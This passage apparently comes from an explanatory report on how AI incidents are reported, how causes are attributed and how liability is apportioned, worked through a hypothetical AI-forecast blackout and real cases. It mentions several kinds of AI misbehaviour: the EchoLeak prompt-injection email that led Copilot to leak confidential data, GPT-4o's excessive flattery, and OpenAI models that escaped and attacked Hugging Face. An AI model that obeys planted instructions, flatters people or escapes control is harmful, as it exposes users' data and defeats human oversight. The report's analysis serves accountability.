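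Missed reports are harder to count than irrelevant ones, but an investigation that NHTSA opened in October 2024 gives some idea of why they matter. Its staff had found four reports under the Standing General Order in which a Tesla with "Full Self-Driving" software engaged crashed after entering an area of poor visibility, from causes such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. Because of those four reports, NHTSA began to examine how the software handles poor visibility in about 2.4 million cars. Like the blackout in the grid example, each crash had a natural cause as well as a possible software cause. If companies had only had to report crashes that their software caused, Tesla might have attributed each one to the weather or to an inattentive driver, and NHTSA might never have been able to compare them.

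Raw report counts can also mislead. Some carmakers learn of a crash within minutes because the car sends them data, while others find out only if a customer complains. The first group will file more reports even if its cars are no more dangerous. NHTSA's figures don't include the distance driven, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from them alone. Reports collected under a weak trigger are good for finding events that deserve investigation, but they cannot show which system is safest.

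The burden of reporting depends largely on how much a company has to write. Arnold and Llerena argue that a law can cover more kinds of event if its reporting requirements are light, and that a simple notice should be enough until the event is over if a quick report would interfere with containing the damage. For the forecasting supplier, a notice might contain the operator's name, the time of the blackout, the software version and a promise to keep the logs. The supplier could fill that in on the first day without taking a view on what part the heat, the failed line or its own forecast played. If ten such notices arrived in one week with the same version number, the regulator would have a good reason to call the supplier before the next heatwave.

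## Finding and measuring each cause's contribution

Attribution means finding out after the event which causes contributed to a harm, and how much. Ten notices with the same version number would be evidence that the faulty update contributed, but the ten operators also faced the same heatwave, and some of them may have neglected their lines. An investigator has to secure the records, reconstruct the sequence of events, list the factors that may have contributed, and test each one by asking what would have happened without it.

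### Keeping the evidence

Collecting the records comes first because some are soon deleted. Weather services keep temperature records for decades, but AI companies delete logs to save storage and protect privacy. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) reports that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI have also agreed to store nothing for some approved customers. In the example of the 30 blackouts, a supplier that kept logs for 30 days would have deleted those from the first heatwave before the second began.

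Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep complete logs for an initial period and extend that period if an investigation becomes necessary. Where an incident would be more likely or more severe, such as in a power grid, they suggest keeping logs longer from the start, even if nobody has reported anything. The incident report could contain a redacted version of the logs, with the full logs available to investigators on request.

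An investigator may also need to rerun the system, which requires the exact version and the settings that control randomness. Even then the result may differ. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that a workshop held by NIST, the US standards agency, identified this as an obstacle to forensic work, because an AI system can produce different outputs under similar conditions and an incident may therefore be hard to reproduce.

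### Where an agent's error comes from

Aviation investigators use the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System to find the causes behind a mistake. It starts from a pilot's unsafe act and also examines the conditions at the time, the supervision and the organisation. Ezell and colleagues propose a similar method for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks using tools such as browsers and databases.

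Suppose that the forecasting system in the grid example is an agent. It fetches temperatures from an online weather service, estimates demand and sends the planner a figure. The framework has three types of factor, each of which suggests a different explanation for the low forecast:

| Type of factor | What it covers | Possible explanation | Most useful records |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Training data and feedback, learning methods, the developer's standing instructions, the code around the model | The training data included very few days this hot | Technical documentation, change logs, logs from each component |
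| Contextual | The task, the tools, the information available | The weather service returned yesterday's temperatures | User prompts, data the agent received, tool versions and errors |
| Cognitive error | Observation, understanding, decision-making, carrying out an action | The agent received a heat warning but gave it no weight | The model's written reasoning, its outputs and actions |

Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive error" to describe how an agent's behaviour went wrong, without assuming that the agent thinks like a person. These errors are closest to the harm, but they arise from the other two types of factor. The three explanations in the table could therefore all be true at once. An agent trained on few hot days might be especially likely to accept yesterday's mild temperatures without question, so the single cause labelled "AI error" in the grid example can itself have several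 causes.

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made the company's GPT-4o model excessively flattering. OpenAI had made several changes to the training, each of which looked beneficial by itself, and suggested that together they may have caused the flattery. A developer that tested each change separately could have missed the problem.

The paper's case study, EchoLeak, shows that identifying a cause can require private records. Researchers found in 2025 that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, reveal confidential data without the user clicking on anything. The email was a contextual factor, and the surrounding code's failure to filter it out was a system factor. The model may have mistaken the hidden instructions for the user's own, or it may have identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. These two errors might need different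 repairs, but nobody outside Microsoft could tell from the public advisories which one had occurred.

The model's written reasoning could help settle such a question, but it is not conclusive, because a model's stated reasons don't always match the process that produced its answer.

For a harm like the blackout, the framework's main limitation is that it is built around the agent. The heatwave appears in it only as temperature data, and the missed inspection has no obvious place. An investigator who used only its categories could explain the bad forecast thoroughly without explaining why the power went off. Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out causes specific to particular fields. They also don't try to measure how much each factor contributed.

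### Testing each factor

Investigators can test the AI's part in the blackout by experiment, which they can't do for the weather. They can rerun the same version of the forecasting agent with the previous day's temperatures and with the correct ones, many times each because its outputs vary. Suppose the forecast is too low in 90 of 100 runs with the old temperatures and in 30 of 100 with the correct ones. Then the old temperatures made a large difference, but the agent also has some other weakness.

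The next step is to find out whether a correct forecast would have kept the power on. Engineers can simulate the grid with more power stations scheduled, but they have to assume what the planner would have done. The last step is to estimate how many people would have died with the power on, probably using the death rate in earlier heatwaves. The evidence gets weaker at each step from the software to the deaths.

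Two large failures in November 2026 show how such an account develops. On the 12th, Microsoft's email and workplace services began to fail around the world. According to IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026), the company's preliminary report described a software defect that had gone unnoticed in its gateway servers since July. A routine switchover in Microsoft Teams increased traffic through those servers while about 14% of capacity was already unavailable for an unrelated reason. As servers failed, their traffic moved to the remaining ones, until more than 80% had stopped responding. The grid example similarly combined a hidden fault, high demand and missing capacity. Microsoft's AI assistant Copilot was among the services that failed, but the company said that AI agents had nothing to do with the outage.

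The next day, a telecommunications failure led the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to halt departures across the United States. The FAA first found that excessive data traffic had overwhelmed its network. On 14 November, its administrator said there was no evidence of an AI-related cause, while investigators were still trying to identify the defective equipment. Just over two weeks later, the contractor L3Harris blamed two incompatible types of router and said a recent upgrade from copper to fibre had made the problem worse, as WPXI's *Routers’ ‘incompatibility’ was cause of nationwide ground stop, FAA contractor says* (2026) reported.

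That explanation is incomplete, because L3Harris did not say why 68 devices of the same model were working normally. It also came from a company that had been installing equipment at one of the sites under investigation. Nothing suggests that AI was involved, but reporting "no evidence" of a cause one day after a failure is much weaker than investigating the cause and ruling it out. A record of the incident should distinguish the two.

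### Known and potential causes

Outsiders can rarely run these tests, so public databases record how confident their editors are about a cause. *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*, by Pittaras and McGregor, describes how experts can infer likely technical causes from public reports. The AI Incident Database does this with its *GMF* (goals, methods and failures) taxonomy. An editor marks a technical failure as "known" if it almost certainly contributed and "potential" if it probably did. The editor also attaches the passages that support the label and can explain the reasoning in a comment, so readers can check the label.

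Counting potential causes as well as known ones can change the statistics a good deal. The database lists "distributional bias", roughly a bias in the data, as a known failure in 39 incidents and a potential one in 25, so including the potential ones could raise the count from 39 to as many as 64.

These grades measure how confident investigators are that something was a cause, not how much it contributed. In the grid example, the heatwave, the low forecast and the failed line could all become "known" causes without anyone learning which of them mattered most. The scheme also has no grade for a cause that investigators have ruled out, or for one that is possible but unlikely. It labels only technical failures in AI systems, so an editor could not use it to grade the heatwave.

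News reports often lack the details needed to find a cause. Ezell and colleagues repeat an example of two crashes involving the same self-driving vehicle, one set off by unexpected braking and the other by a misread stop sign. A database might list both crashes under the same type of harm and technical cause, even though an engineer would need to fix a different problem in each.

Combining databases doesn't solve this either. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) compared the AI Incident Database with the AIAAIC Repository, another public collection, using data from May 2024. It found that neither had enough detail to identify causes and that only six fields matched: the incident's number, title, description and date, and the system's developer and deployer. Researchers could use those fields to find duplicates, but not to compare why systems fail.

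### The attributable fraction

Epidemiologists face a similar problem when they study smoking and lung cancer. They often can't tell whether a particular smoker would have fallen ill anyway, but they can compare large groups. The attributable fraction is the share of the harm among people exposed to a cause that would not have occurred without it:

Attributable fraction = 1 − P0/P1

P1 is the probability of the harm with the cause, and P0 is the probability without it. If an AI system raises the yearly chance of an outage from 1% to 4%, the fraction is 1 − 1/4, or 0.75. Across 100 similar grids operating for ten years each, one would expect 40 outages with the system and 10 without it, so the system accounts for 30 of the 40.

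Climate scientists use the same formula for extreme weather. They compare the chance of a heatwave in today's climate with its chance in a simulated climate without human emissions. If emissions had raised the yearly chance of the heatwave in the grid example from 2% to 10%, the fraction would be 0.8, and even the heatwave, which seems the most natural cause of the blackout, would be largely attributable to human activity.

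The formula also works for the repeated runs of the forecasting agent. The forecast was too low in 90% of runs with the old temperatures and 30% with the correct ones, so the fraction of low forecasts, not deaths, attributable to the old temperatures is 1 − 30/90, or 0.67.

Like but-for savings, attributable fractions count some deaths more than once. In the grid example, the fractions are 1 for the heatwave, 0.67 for the AI error and 0.5 for the maintenance lapse, which sum to 2.17.

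The fraction does not always give the chance that the AI system caused a particular outage. If the system only ever adds outages, a fraction of 0.75 does mean a 75% chance that it caused any given one. But suppose it prevents all the outages that would have happened without it and causes new ones on other days. The chance of an outage could still be 1% without the system and 4% with it, and the fraction 0.75, yet the system would have caused every outage that occurred.

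The opposite case may be more common. Suppose a forecasting system lowers the yearly chance of an outage from 4% to 1%. The formula gives 1 − 4/1, or −3, because the system prevents far more outages than it causes. An investigator may still find that the system's error caused the one outage that did occur. A regulator deciding whether grids should use the system needs the formula's result, but a bereaved family will care more about the investigator's finding.

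The hardest part in practice is finding P0. An incident database covers the years with incidents, but the formula also requires data on the years without them. Suppose a database lists 50 outages, 40 of them on grids that used AI. Outages were four times as common with AI if both groups of grids had 1,000 years of operation, but equally common if the grids with AI had 4,000 years and the others 1,000. Even correct rates can mislead, because operators with old and overloaded grids may be the most eager to buy an AI system.

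### The Shapley value

Someone who has to divide 60 deaths among three causes needs shares that sum to 60. A government might want this for its annual statistics, so that deaths attributed to heat, software and poor maintenance don't exceed the number of people who died. One method is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the gains of a group among its members. To apply it to harm, an analyst introduces the causes one at a time, records how many deaths each one adds, and averages each cause's number over every possible order.

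For a cause i in a set N of n causes, the formula is:

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every group S of causes other than i, including the empty group. The number of causes in S is |S|, and the harm from S is v(S). The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the causes in S come before i, and the last bracket is the harm that i adds to S.

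With three causes there are six orders, so the calculation for the grid example is short:

| Order | Added by heatwave | Added by AI error | Added by lapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatwave, AI error, lapse | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Heatwave, lapse, AI error | 10 | 40 | 10 |
| AI error, heatwave, lapse | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| AI error, lapse, heatwave | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Lapse, heatwave, AI error | 20 | 40 | 0 |
| Lapse, AI error, heatwave | 60 | 0 | 0 |
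| Total | 190 | 100 | 70 |
| Average (total ÷ 6) | 31.7 | 16.7 | 11.7 |

The averages sum to 60, apart from rounding. A simpler calculation gives the same averages, because the Shapley value divides each death equally among the causes it needed. The AI error gets half of the 20 deaths that needed only the heatwave and the error, and a third of the 20 that needed all three causes, for a total of 16.7.

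A simpler method scales down the but-for savings of 60, 40 and 30 until they sum to 60. The shares would be about 27.7 for the heatwave, 18.5 for the AI error and 13.8 for the lapse, which seem just as reasonable. But in the two-supplier variant, removing either error alone saves nobody, so this method would give both suppliers a share of zero. The Shapley value gives each of them 5 deaths, because in some orders its error comes before the other's and does all the damage.

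However, adding a second faulty AI system oddly makes AI look less important in this result. The two errors together have a share of 10 deaths, while a single error had 16.7. The heatwave's share rises to 36.7 and the lapse's to 13.3, although neither the weather nor the line has changed.

### Why the shares are fragile

The shares also depend on how the investigator divides the causes. Suppose one company both supplied the forecast and maintained the lines, and the investigator treats its two failures as a single cause, which leaves only two possible orders. If the heatwave comes first, it adds 10 deaths and the company adds 50. If the company comes first, it adds none and the heatwave adds 60. The heatwave's average is therefore 35 and the company's is 25, compared with a total of 28.3 for the company's two failures when they were counted separately. The company's total is lower because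 its share of the 20 deaths that needed all three causes falls from two thirds to half.

Splitting a cause has the opposite effect. If the low forecast needed both old temperatures and a missing check in the software, an investigator could list these as two causes. Their combined share would be 23.3, compared with 16.7 for the single "AI error". Although both lists could be accurate, a supplier would therefore want the report to describe its failures as one broad cause, while the grid operator would want each failure listed separately.

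Another problem is that most of the death tolls used in the calculation are estimates. The three causes can be present or absent in eight combinations, and only one of them happened. The death tolls for the other seven have to be estimated, except perhaps the one with no causes, which we can assume is zero. If the estimate for the heatwave and the AI error without the lapse rises from 30 deaths to 40, the lapse's share falls from 11.7 deaths to 8.3, although nothing about the actual blackout has changed. More causes require many more estimates, since ten causes have 1,024 combinations.

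The phrase "without the AI error" is ambiguous. It could mean with a perfect forecast, with the forecast a competent human would have made, or with the forecast the operator's previous software would have made. If the previous software would have been almost as wrong, replacing it with AI added few deaths, even though the AI's error was serious. Investigators should state which comparison they used, because a supplier will probably prefer a comparison with the old software, while a lawyer for a victim's family will probably prefer one with a perfect forecast.

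The shares are less useful than the simple savings for preventing the next blackout. Correcting the forecast would have saved 40 people, and an engineer who saw only the figure of 16.7 would undervalue the repair. The shares are better suited to dividing a total, whether in statistics or as one input when a court divides compensation. A report should record the facts needed to calculate the shares later, with a different method if necessary, rather than ask anyone to estimate them.

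### What a report should record

The OECD paper *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out 29 criteria for a reporting form that governments could share. Seven are mandatory: the title, the description, how the AI was related to the incident, who is submitting the report, supporting material, severity and the type of harm. The date, the country and the name and version of the AI system are optional. A regulator with only the mandatory answers might therefore be unable to connect the 30 blackouts with one update.

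The most important criterion for attribution is how the AI was related to the incident. The submitter can choose more than one answer from direct cause, contributing factor, failure to act, overreliance or misuse, human error, failure to comply with the law, and "other". This allows for mixed cases, such as a planner who relied too much on a bad forecast. However, the framework defines a "direct cause" as the primary reason for the incident and a "contributing factor" as a secondary one, so the submitter has to rank the AI against the other causes. The OECD's own definition of an AI incident does not require this ranking.

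The form also has no field for a heatwave. "Human error" covers only people who develop, operate or use the AI, so it doesn't fit the maintenance crew. Both causes would have to go under "other" or in the free text, where a researcher would struggle to count them. A separate criterion for incidents linked to the interaction of several AI systems doesn't apply, because the two suppliers' systems never interacted.

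The reporting template that Sidhu and colleagues propose is better in several of these respects, though it also has gaps:

| Information needed later | OECD framework | Sidhu and colleagues' template |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Optional | Required, marked as known, estimated or unknown |
| Version of the AI system | Optional | Required |
| Several AI systems | Optional field for interaction | Separate entry for each system |
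| Natural causes | "Other" or free text | One box for all "external factors" |
| Confidence in each cause | No field | No field |
| Harm expected without each cause | No field | No field |

Sidhu and colleagues also ask for a description of what the system did, without causal explanations, and put suspected causes in a separate part of the form. This is a good idea because the description should still be correct if the first theory is wrong. But a single box for external factors would group a heatwave, a cyberattack and a contractor's mistake together.

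The OECD can reasonably reply that its framework is meant for anyone to use. A patient or a journalist may not know which version of a system was running, and a long list of compulsory questions would discourage them from reporting. Perset and colleagues expect some authorities to make more criteria mandatory, and suggest that additional guidelines could be used to collect information about causes from people with privileged access. A grid operator and its supplier would have such access.

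Companies like these could fill in one row for every suspected cause, whether or not it involves AI, and update the rows as they learn more. A week after the blackout, the operator's list might look like this:

| Suspected cause | Evidence so far | Status | Who holds the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatwave | Record temperatures and demand | Known | Weather service, operator |
| Low AI forecast | Forecast well below actual demand | Potential | Supplier |
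| Failed line | Time of failure, missed inspection | Potential | Maintenance contractor |
| Planner's decision | Schedule matched the forecast | Not yet examined | Operator |
| Cyberattack | No sign of intrusion after a full check | Ruled out | Operator |

"Not yet examined" and "ruled out" are separate entries so that a reader can tell an open question from a settled one. The list should also include any other AI system that did the same job, even if nobody used its output, since an investigator might otherwise never learn about the second supplier. The operator should keep the measurements that support each row: forecast and actual demand, the power stations scheduled, the spare capacity, and the times at which each part of the grid failed. Estimates of how many people would have survived if each cause had been absent can wait for the final report, which should give a range and explain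 the comparison.

Incident forms can't supply figures for days when nothing went wrong, so a regulator that wanted to calculate attributable fractions would have to ask every supplier, perhaps once a year, how many grids had used each version of its software and for how long. It would also need similar figures from operators that don't use AI, while enough of them remain for a comparison.

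## Liability when several causes contributed

After investigators identify the causes of a harm, a court still has to decide who pays for it. Dividing legal responsibility or compensation among several parties is called apportionment. The rules for it vary so much that two courts could accept the same findings about the blackout in the grid example but order the AI supplier to pay very different amounts.

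A few assumptions make the amounts easy to compare. Each death entitles a family to $1 million. The forecasting supplier and the maintenance contractor were both careless, but the grid operator was not. The experts can tell which causes each death required, which real experts could not do. Ten people would have died from the heat alone, so nobody owes anything for them. The other 50 deaths break down like this:

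| Deaths | Causes each death required | Who may have to pay |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Heatwave and AI error | Supplier |
| 10 | Heatwave and maintenance lapse | Contractor |
| 20 | All three | Supplier and contractor |

### Joint and several liability

The supplier alone owes $20 million for the deaths in the first row, since the contractor had no part in them. The 20 deaths that required both failures are harder. Under joint and several liability, each family can recover all its compensation from either wrongdoer, who can then claim a contribution from the other. Under several liability, each wrongdoer pays only its own share. Suppose the court assigns 60% of the fault for these deaths to the supplier and 40% to the contractor. The totals, in millions of dollars, then depend on who has money:

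| Situation | Rule | Supplier pays | Contractor pays | Families go without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both can pay | Either | 32 | 18 | 0 |
| Contractor is bankrupt | Joint and several | 40 | 0 | 10 |
| Contractor is bankrupt | Several | 32 | 0 | 18 |
| Supplier is bankrupt | Joint and several | 0 | 30 | 20 |
| Supplier is bankrupt | Several | 0 | 18 | 32 |

The choice of rule changes who finally pays only when a defendant can't pay its share. Defenders of joint and several liability usually argue that each of those 20 people would have lived if either company had been careful, so neither can complain much about paying in full. Critics object that claimants will pursue whoever is richest, even if its fault was slight, and many US states have limited or abolished the rule. In an AI case the richest defendant will often be the developer. But the forecasting supplier might be a small start-up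 that can't pay, and the contractor would then have to cover its share of the damages.

Joint and several liability is most useful in the two-supplier variant. If the court accepts that both errors were causes, the families can claim damages for all 40 deaths from either forecasting firm, and the firms can argue between themselves about how to divide the bill. If the court applies the but-for test strictly, neither firm owes anything. Apportionment can't correct that result, because it starts only after the court has decided which firms caused the harm.

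### Apportionment by fault

Courts mostly set shares like the table's 60% and 40% by comparing fault: how careless each party was, how obvious the danger was, and how easily it could have been avoided. A crew that signed off on an inspection it never did might get a larger share than a firm whose software failed after careful testing. Causation alone would better support an equal split, because each of the 20 shared deaths required both failures.

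Juries usually divide fault among people and companies, so they assign none to the heatwave, although nobody would have died without it. The Shapley value attributed more than half of the 60 deaths to the heatwave. In court, the remaining defendants are liable for that share.

Without the invented experts, each of the 60 families can show at most a 67% chance that a correct forecast would have saved their relative. A court that requires only "more likely than not" could make the supplier liable for all 60 deaths, or $60 million, although its error caused only 40. If the error had caused 25 deaths, the supplier would owe nothing under the same rule. A court could avoid both results by awarding each family 67% of its claim, for a total of $40 million. The supplier would then pay for the harm it caused, but the 40 families owed full compensation would get only two thirds of it.

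### Intervening acts and foreseeability

A supplier may owe nothing if a court decides that an intervening act broke the connection between its error and the harm. Courts usually ask whether the later act was foreseeable. The supplier sold the forecast for planners to use, so a planner's accepting it is foreseeable, and the supplier still owes $40 million. If the planner saw that the system had predicted winter-level demand for July and used the figure anyway, a court might well hold the operator liable instead.

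Deliberate crimes have traditionally been more likely to break the causal connection. Suppose a hacker feeds false temperatures to the forecasting system. The supplier could blame the hacker, but if its carelessness was leaving the system open to tampering, the attack is what it should have guarded against. The first version of New York's RAISE Act had a clause on such acts that the current law lacks. Arnold gives a practical reason for holding developers liable in these cases. People who already know they are breaking the law are hard to deter with lawsuits, and developers have the most control over who gets hold of a powerful system.

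A second AI system might also come between the error and the harm, such as a trading agent that sells power abroad because the forecast was low. The law professor Gabriel Weil points out in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI’s hack of Hugging Face?* that current law does not treat an AI system as a person with duties of its own. A court would therefore probably look at the companies behind both systems and ask whether the forecasting supplier could have foreseen the agent's reaction.

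### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system engaged. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. According to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. It hit a parked SUV that Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside. She died, and he was severely injured.

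In August 2025, a federal jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, as Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) reports. The jury awarded $329 million, made up of $129 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. Florida has largely abolished joint and several liability, so Tesla owed only its 33% share of the compensation, which CBT News breaks down as $19.5 million for Benavides' estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. McGee had already settled with both.

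The split of fault did not reduce the punitive damages, which punish a defendant for its own conduct. Tesla therefore owes about $243 million, less than a fifth of which depended on its share of the fault. That total is nearly twice the entire compensation for the crash, even though someone else was mostly at fault.

Tesla's main argument is that McGee alone caused the crash. The plaintiffs answer that Tesla had misled him about how safe Autopilot was (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). If they are right, his inattention was a foreseeable result of Tesla's conduct and could hardly relieve the company of liability. Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, and in November it was still asking the court to vacate the award (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash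 Verdict*). Even if the verdict survives, the percentages this jury assigned won't bind juries in other cases.

### The EU's Product Liability Directive

Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, McGee's fault would not have reduced what Tesla owed the victims. Under Article 13, a producer's liability is not reduced when a third party's act or omission contributed to the damage, but the producer can claim against the third party under national law. A court may reduce the award only if the injured person was also at fault. Tesla would have owed the full $129 million, though the Directive doesn't provide for punitive damages.

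In the grid example, the supplier would owe the families $40 million no matter how negligent the contractor was. The families would have to prove a defect, the damage and a causal link between them, but not that the supplier was careless. Mondaq's *Navigating The Evolving Product Liability Landscape* explains that the Directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product and covers defects that arise from later updates. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, so a forecast that stayed within its documented error could still be defective, although it might not count as a "malfunction" under the draft guidance on Article 73.

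The Directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property and private data. It does not cover lost money, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), so the grid operator couldn't use it to recover lost revenue.

Families would struggle to prove a defect in software they have never seen, so the Directive includes several aids:

- A court can order the supplier to disclose evidence once the claim is plausible. If the supplier refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
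- A court presumes a causal link if the product was defective and the damage is of a kind that typically results from such a defect.
- If proof is excessively difficult because of technical complexity, a court can presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided that the claimant shows they are likely.

The supplier can rebut each presumption. The duty to disclose covers only evidence the supplier has, so a firm that routinely deleted its logs after 30 days may have nothing to disclose. In the two-supplier variant, each firm could try to rebut the presumed causal link by proving that the other forecast was just as bad. The Directive doesn't define causation, so whether this argument works depends on national law.

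EU states have until 9 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law, and many will be late. About two months before the deadline, Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) listed only Hungary and Croatia as finished, 12 other states as under way, and 13, including France and Spain, as having made no significant progress. Germany has since passed its law. According to *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, parliament scheduled the vote for 8 October, and the new rules apply from the day of the deadline. Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament on 4 December, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). A directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies, so until Austria acts, its courts would have to decide a claim against the supplier under the old law, interpreted as far as possible to fit the Directive.

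The drafts also differ, although the Directive is supposed to make national laws uniform. Finland and Sweden dropped the word "excessive", so claimants there need to show only that proof is difficult. The SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* reports that German market surveillance authorities must also disclose relevant information. If a supplier reports a fault to such an authority, the victims' lawyers may therefore eventually read the report.

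The new rules apply only to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A forecasting system sold before then stays under the 1985 directive, although Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* warns that a substantial modification or update may bring an older product under the new rules.

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help with claims based on fault, for instance against a company that uses an AI system carelessly. It would have let courts presume a causal link between that carelessness and the AI's output. The Commission formally withdrew it in the second half of 2025, according to *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026). *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for AI liability legislation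 in October 2026, and that the centre-right replied that the AI Act was enough. But the AI Act gives victims no right to compensation. For now, a family suing the grid operator for relying on a bad forecast would have to prove fault and causation under ordinary national law.

### Natural events as a defence

The supplier could also blame the heat. In common-law countries, a defendant can sometimes plead an act of God, a natural event so extraordinary that reasonable care could not have guarded against it. In *Nichols v Marsland* (1876), exceptional rain burst the banks of a landowner's ornamental lakes, and the flood destroyed four bridges. She didn't have to pay, because the jury found that she had not been negligent and could not have anticipated the rain. In *Greenock Corporation v Caledonian Railway* (1917), a town diverted a stream to make a paddling pool, and extraordinary rain flooded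 a railway. The House of Lords held the town liable.

A company that sells demand forecasts can't easily defend itself by calling a heatwave an act of God, because operators buy the forecasts partly to cope with hot days. Each record summer also makes the next one easier to foresee. The heat still reduces what the supplier owes, because ten people would have died anyway, but that reduction follows from causation and requires no special defence.

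Some US environmental statutes allow the defence only when outside causes were wholly responsible. CERCLA, the 1980 law on cleaning up contaminated sites, excuses a polluter who proves that the release was caused "solely" by an act of God, an act of war, an unconnected third party, or some combination of these. A polluter who blames a third party must also show that it took due care itself. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 has a similar rule. Under a rule like this, the forecasting supplier would still owe $40 million unless its forecast had made no difference, so that the heatwave and the skipped inspection caused every death.

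The word "solely" is useful when a harm has several causes because nobody has to weigh them, so a hotter day does not by itself excuse the supplier. Courts have also read the exception narrowly. In *United States v Stringfellow* (1987), a federal court in California refused to excuse companies whose waste had spread from a dump in heavy rain, because the rain was foreseeable and proper drainage could have prevented the harm.

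This would be harsh on a company that contributed very little, so US courts allow it to pay less if there is a reasonable basis for dividing the harm. In *Burlington Northern v United States* (2009), the Supreme Court accepted a trial judge's estimate that two railways were responsible for 9% of the contamination at a chemical site in California. The judge had multiplied the railways' share of the land (19%), the share of the time the land was in use (45%) and the share of the pollution involving chemicals spilled there (two thirds), which gives about 6%. He then increased this by half to allow for error. The estimate was rough, but it used facts that anyone could check, and a court could make a similar one for a blackout if it had a good record of what happened.

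### Nuclear accidents and Fukushima

Nuclear liability treaties go further than CERCLA. The Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963 make the operator of a nuclear plant liable without fault, direct nearly all claims to the operator rather than its suppliers, and require it to carry insurance or other financial security. If a nuclear incident and some other event together cause damage, the conventions also treat the other event's share as nuclear damage when nobody can reasonably separate the two.

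This rule matters most when the evidence is poor. Suppose again that the AI error killed 25 of the 60 people but nobody can tell which. Under the "more likely than not" standard, the supplier owes nothing. If an equivalent of the nuclear rule applied to AI, the supplier could owe up to $60 million, because nobody can separate the 25 deaths from the other 35. The uncertainty then counts against the company with the dangerous technology instead of against the victims. That seems fair to a reactor operator, who holds most of the evidence, but it is less fair to a forecasting firm, which may know nothing about the lines.

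Both conventions originally excused the operator if the incident was directly due to a "grave natural disaster of an exceptional character", unless national law provided otherwise. Amendments in 1997 and 2004 removed this exemption for states that accept them, but kept the exemption for war.

Japan belonged to neither convention in 2011, but its own nuclear compensation law contained nearly the same exemption. On 11 March that year, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake and a tsunami led to meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant. The government took the view that the exemption did not apply because it was for disasters beyond anything people had imagined, although this disaster seemed as likely to qualify as any. The plant's operator, TEPCO, accepted liability. A shareholder sued the government over its position, and the Tokyo District Court rejected the claim in 2012.

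The narrow reading protected the victims only because the state provided money. TEPCO had financial security of 120 billion yen for the site, while compensation has since passed 10 trillion yen, more than 80 times as much. The government set up a public body to fund the payments, and TEPCO and other nuclear operators have to repay the money over decades. If the government had applied the exemption, TEPCO would have owed nothing for the accident, although inquiries later criticised it for failing to prepare for a large tsunami. An exemption for exceptional disasters tends to reward companies in TEPCO's position, where the natural event is enormous but better preparation would still have helped.

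### Strict liability for AI catastrophes

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) includes nuclear energy among its models for holding frontier AI developers accountable. Others start from the US doctrine of abnormally dangerous activities, which makes someone who blasts with explosives or keeps a tiger liable for the resulting harm even if they were careful. Ryan Calo, a law professor quoted in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), says courts are unlikely to apply this doctrine to AI makers under current law.

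Weil argues for strict liability, which in Weil's view is meant for serious risks that remain after reasonable precautions. To win a negligence case, a victim has to establish what reasonable care means for training and containing a frontier model. That is hard because developers hold most of the evidence, and even they can't verify that a model is safe. OpenAI's precautions before the Hugging Face break-in were not obviously careless, yet its models escaped.

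The Future of Life Institute has drafted a model law, summarised in its *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026). A frontier developer would be strictly liable if, in a single event or over any 12 months, its model caused at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage, or significantly disrupted critical infrastructure. If several frontier developers were involved, they would be jointly and severally liable and would divide the damages among themselves by causal contribution rather than fault. A developer could not defend itself by arguing that the model had acted on its own.

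Bills in Rhode Island and New York take a narrower approach, as Weil describes them. They would hold the developer liable, however careful it was, when an AI system does something that would make a human liable and no user or intermediary intended or negligently allowed it. An Illinois bill would instead protect developers from liability for large-scale harm if they had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety reports. OpenAI supported that bill, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). By October 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's chief executive had suggested a liability framework for models that can carry out cyberattacks by themselves.

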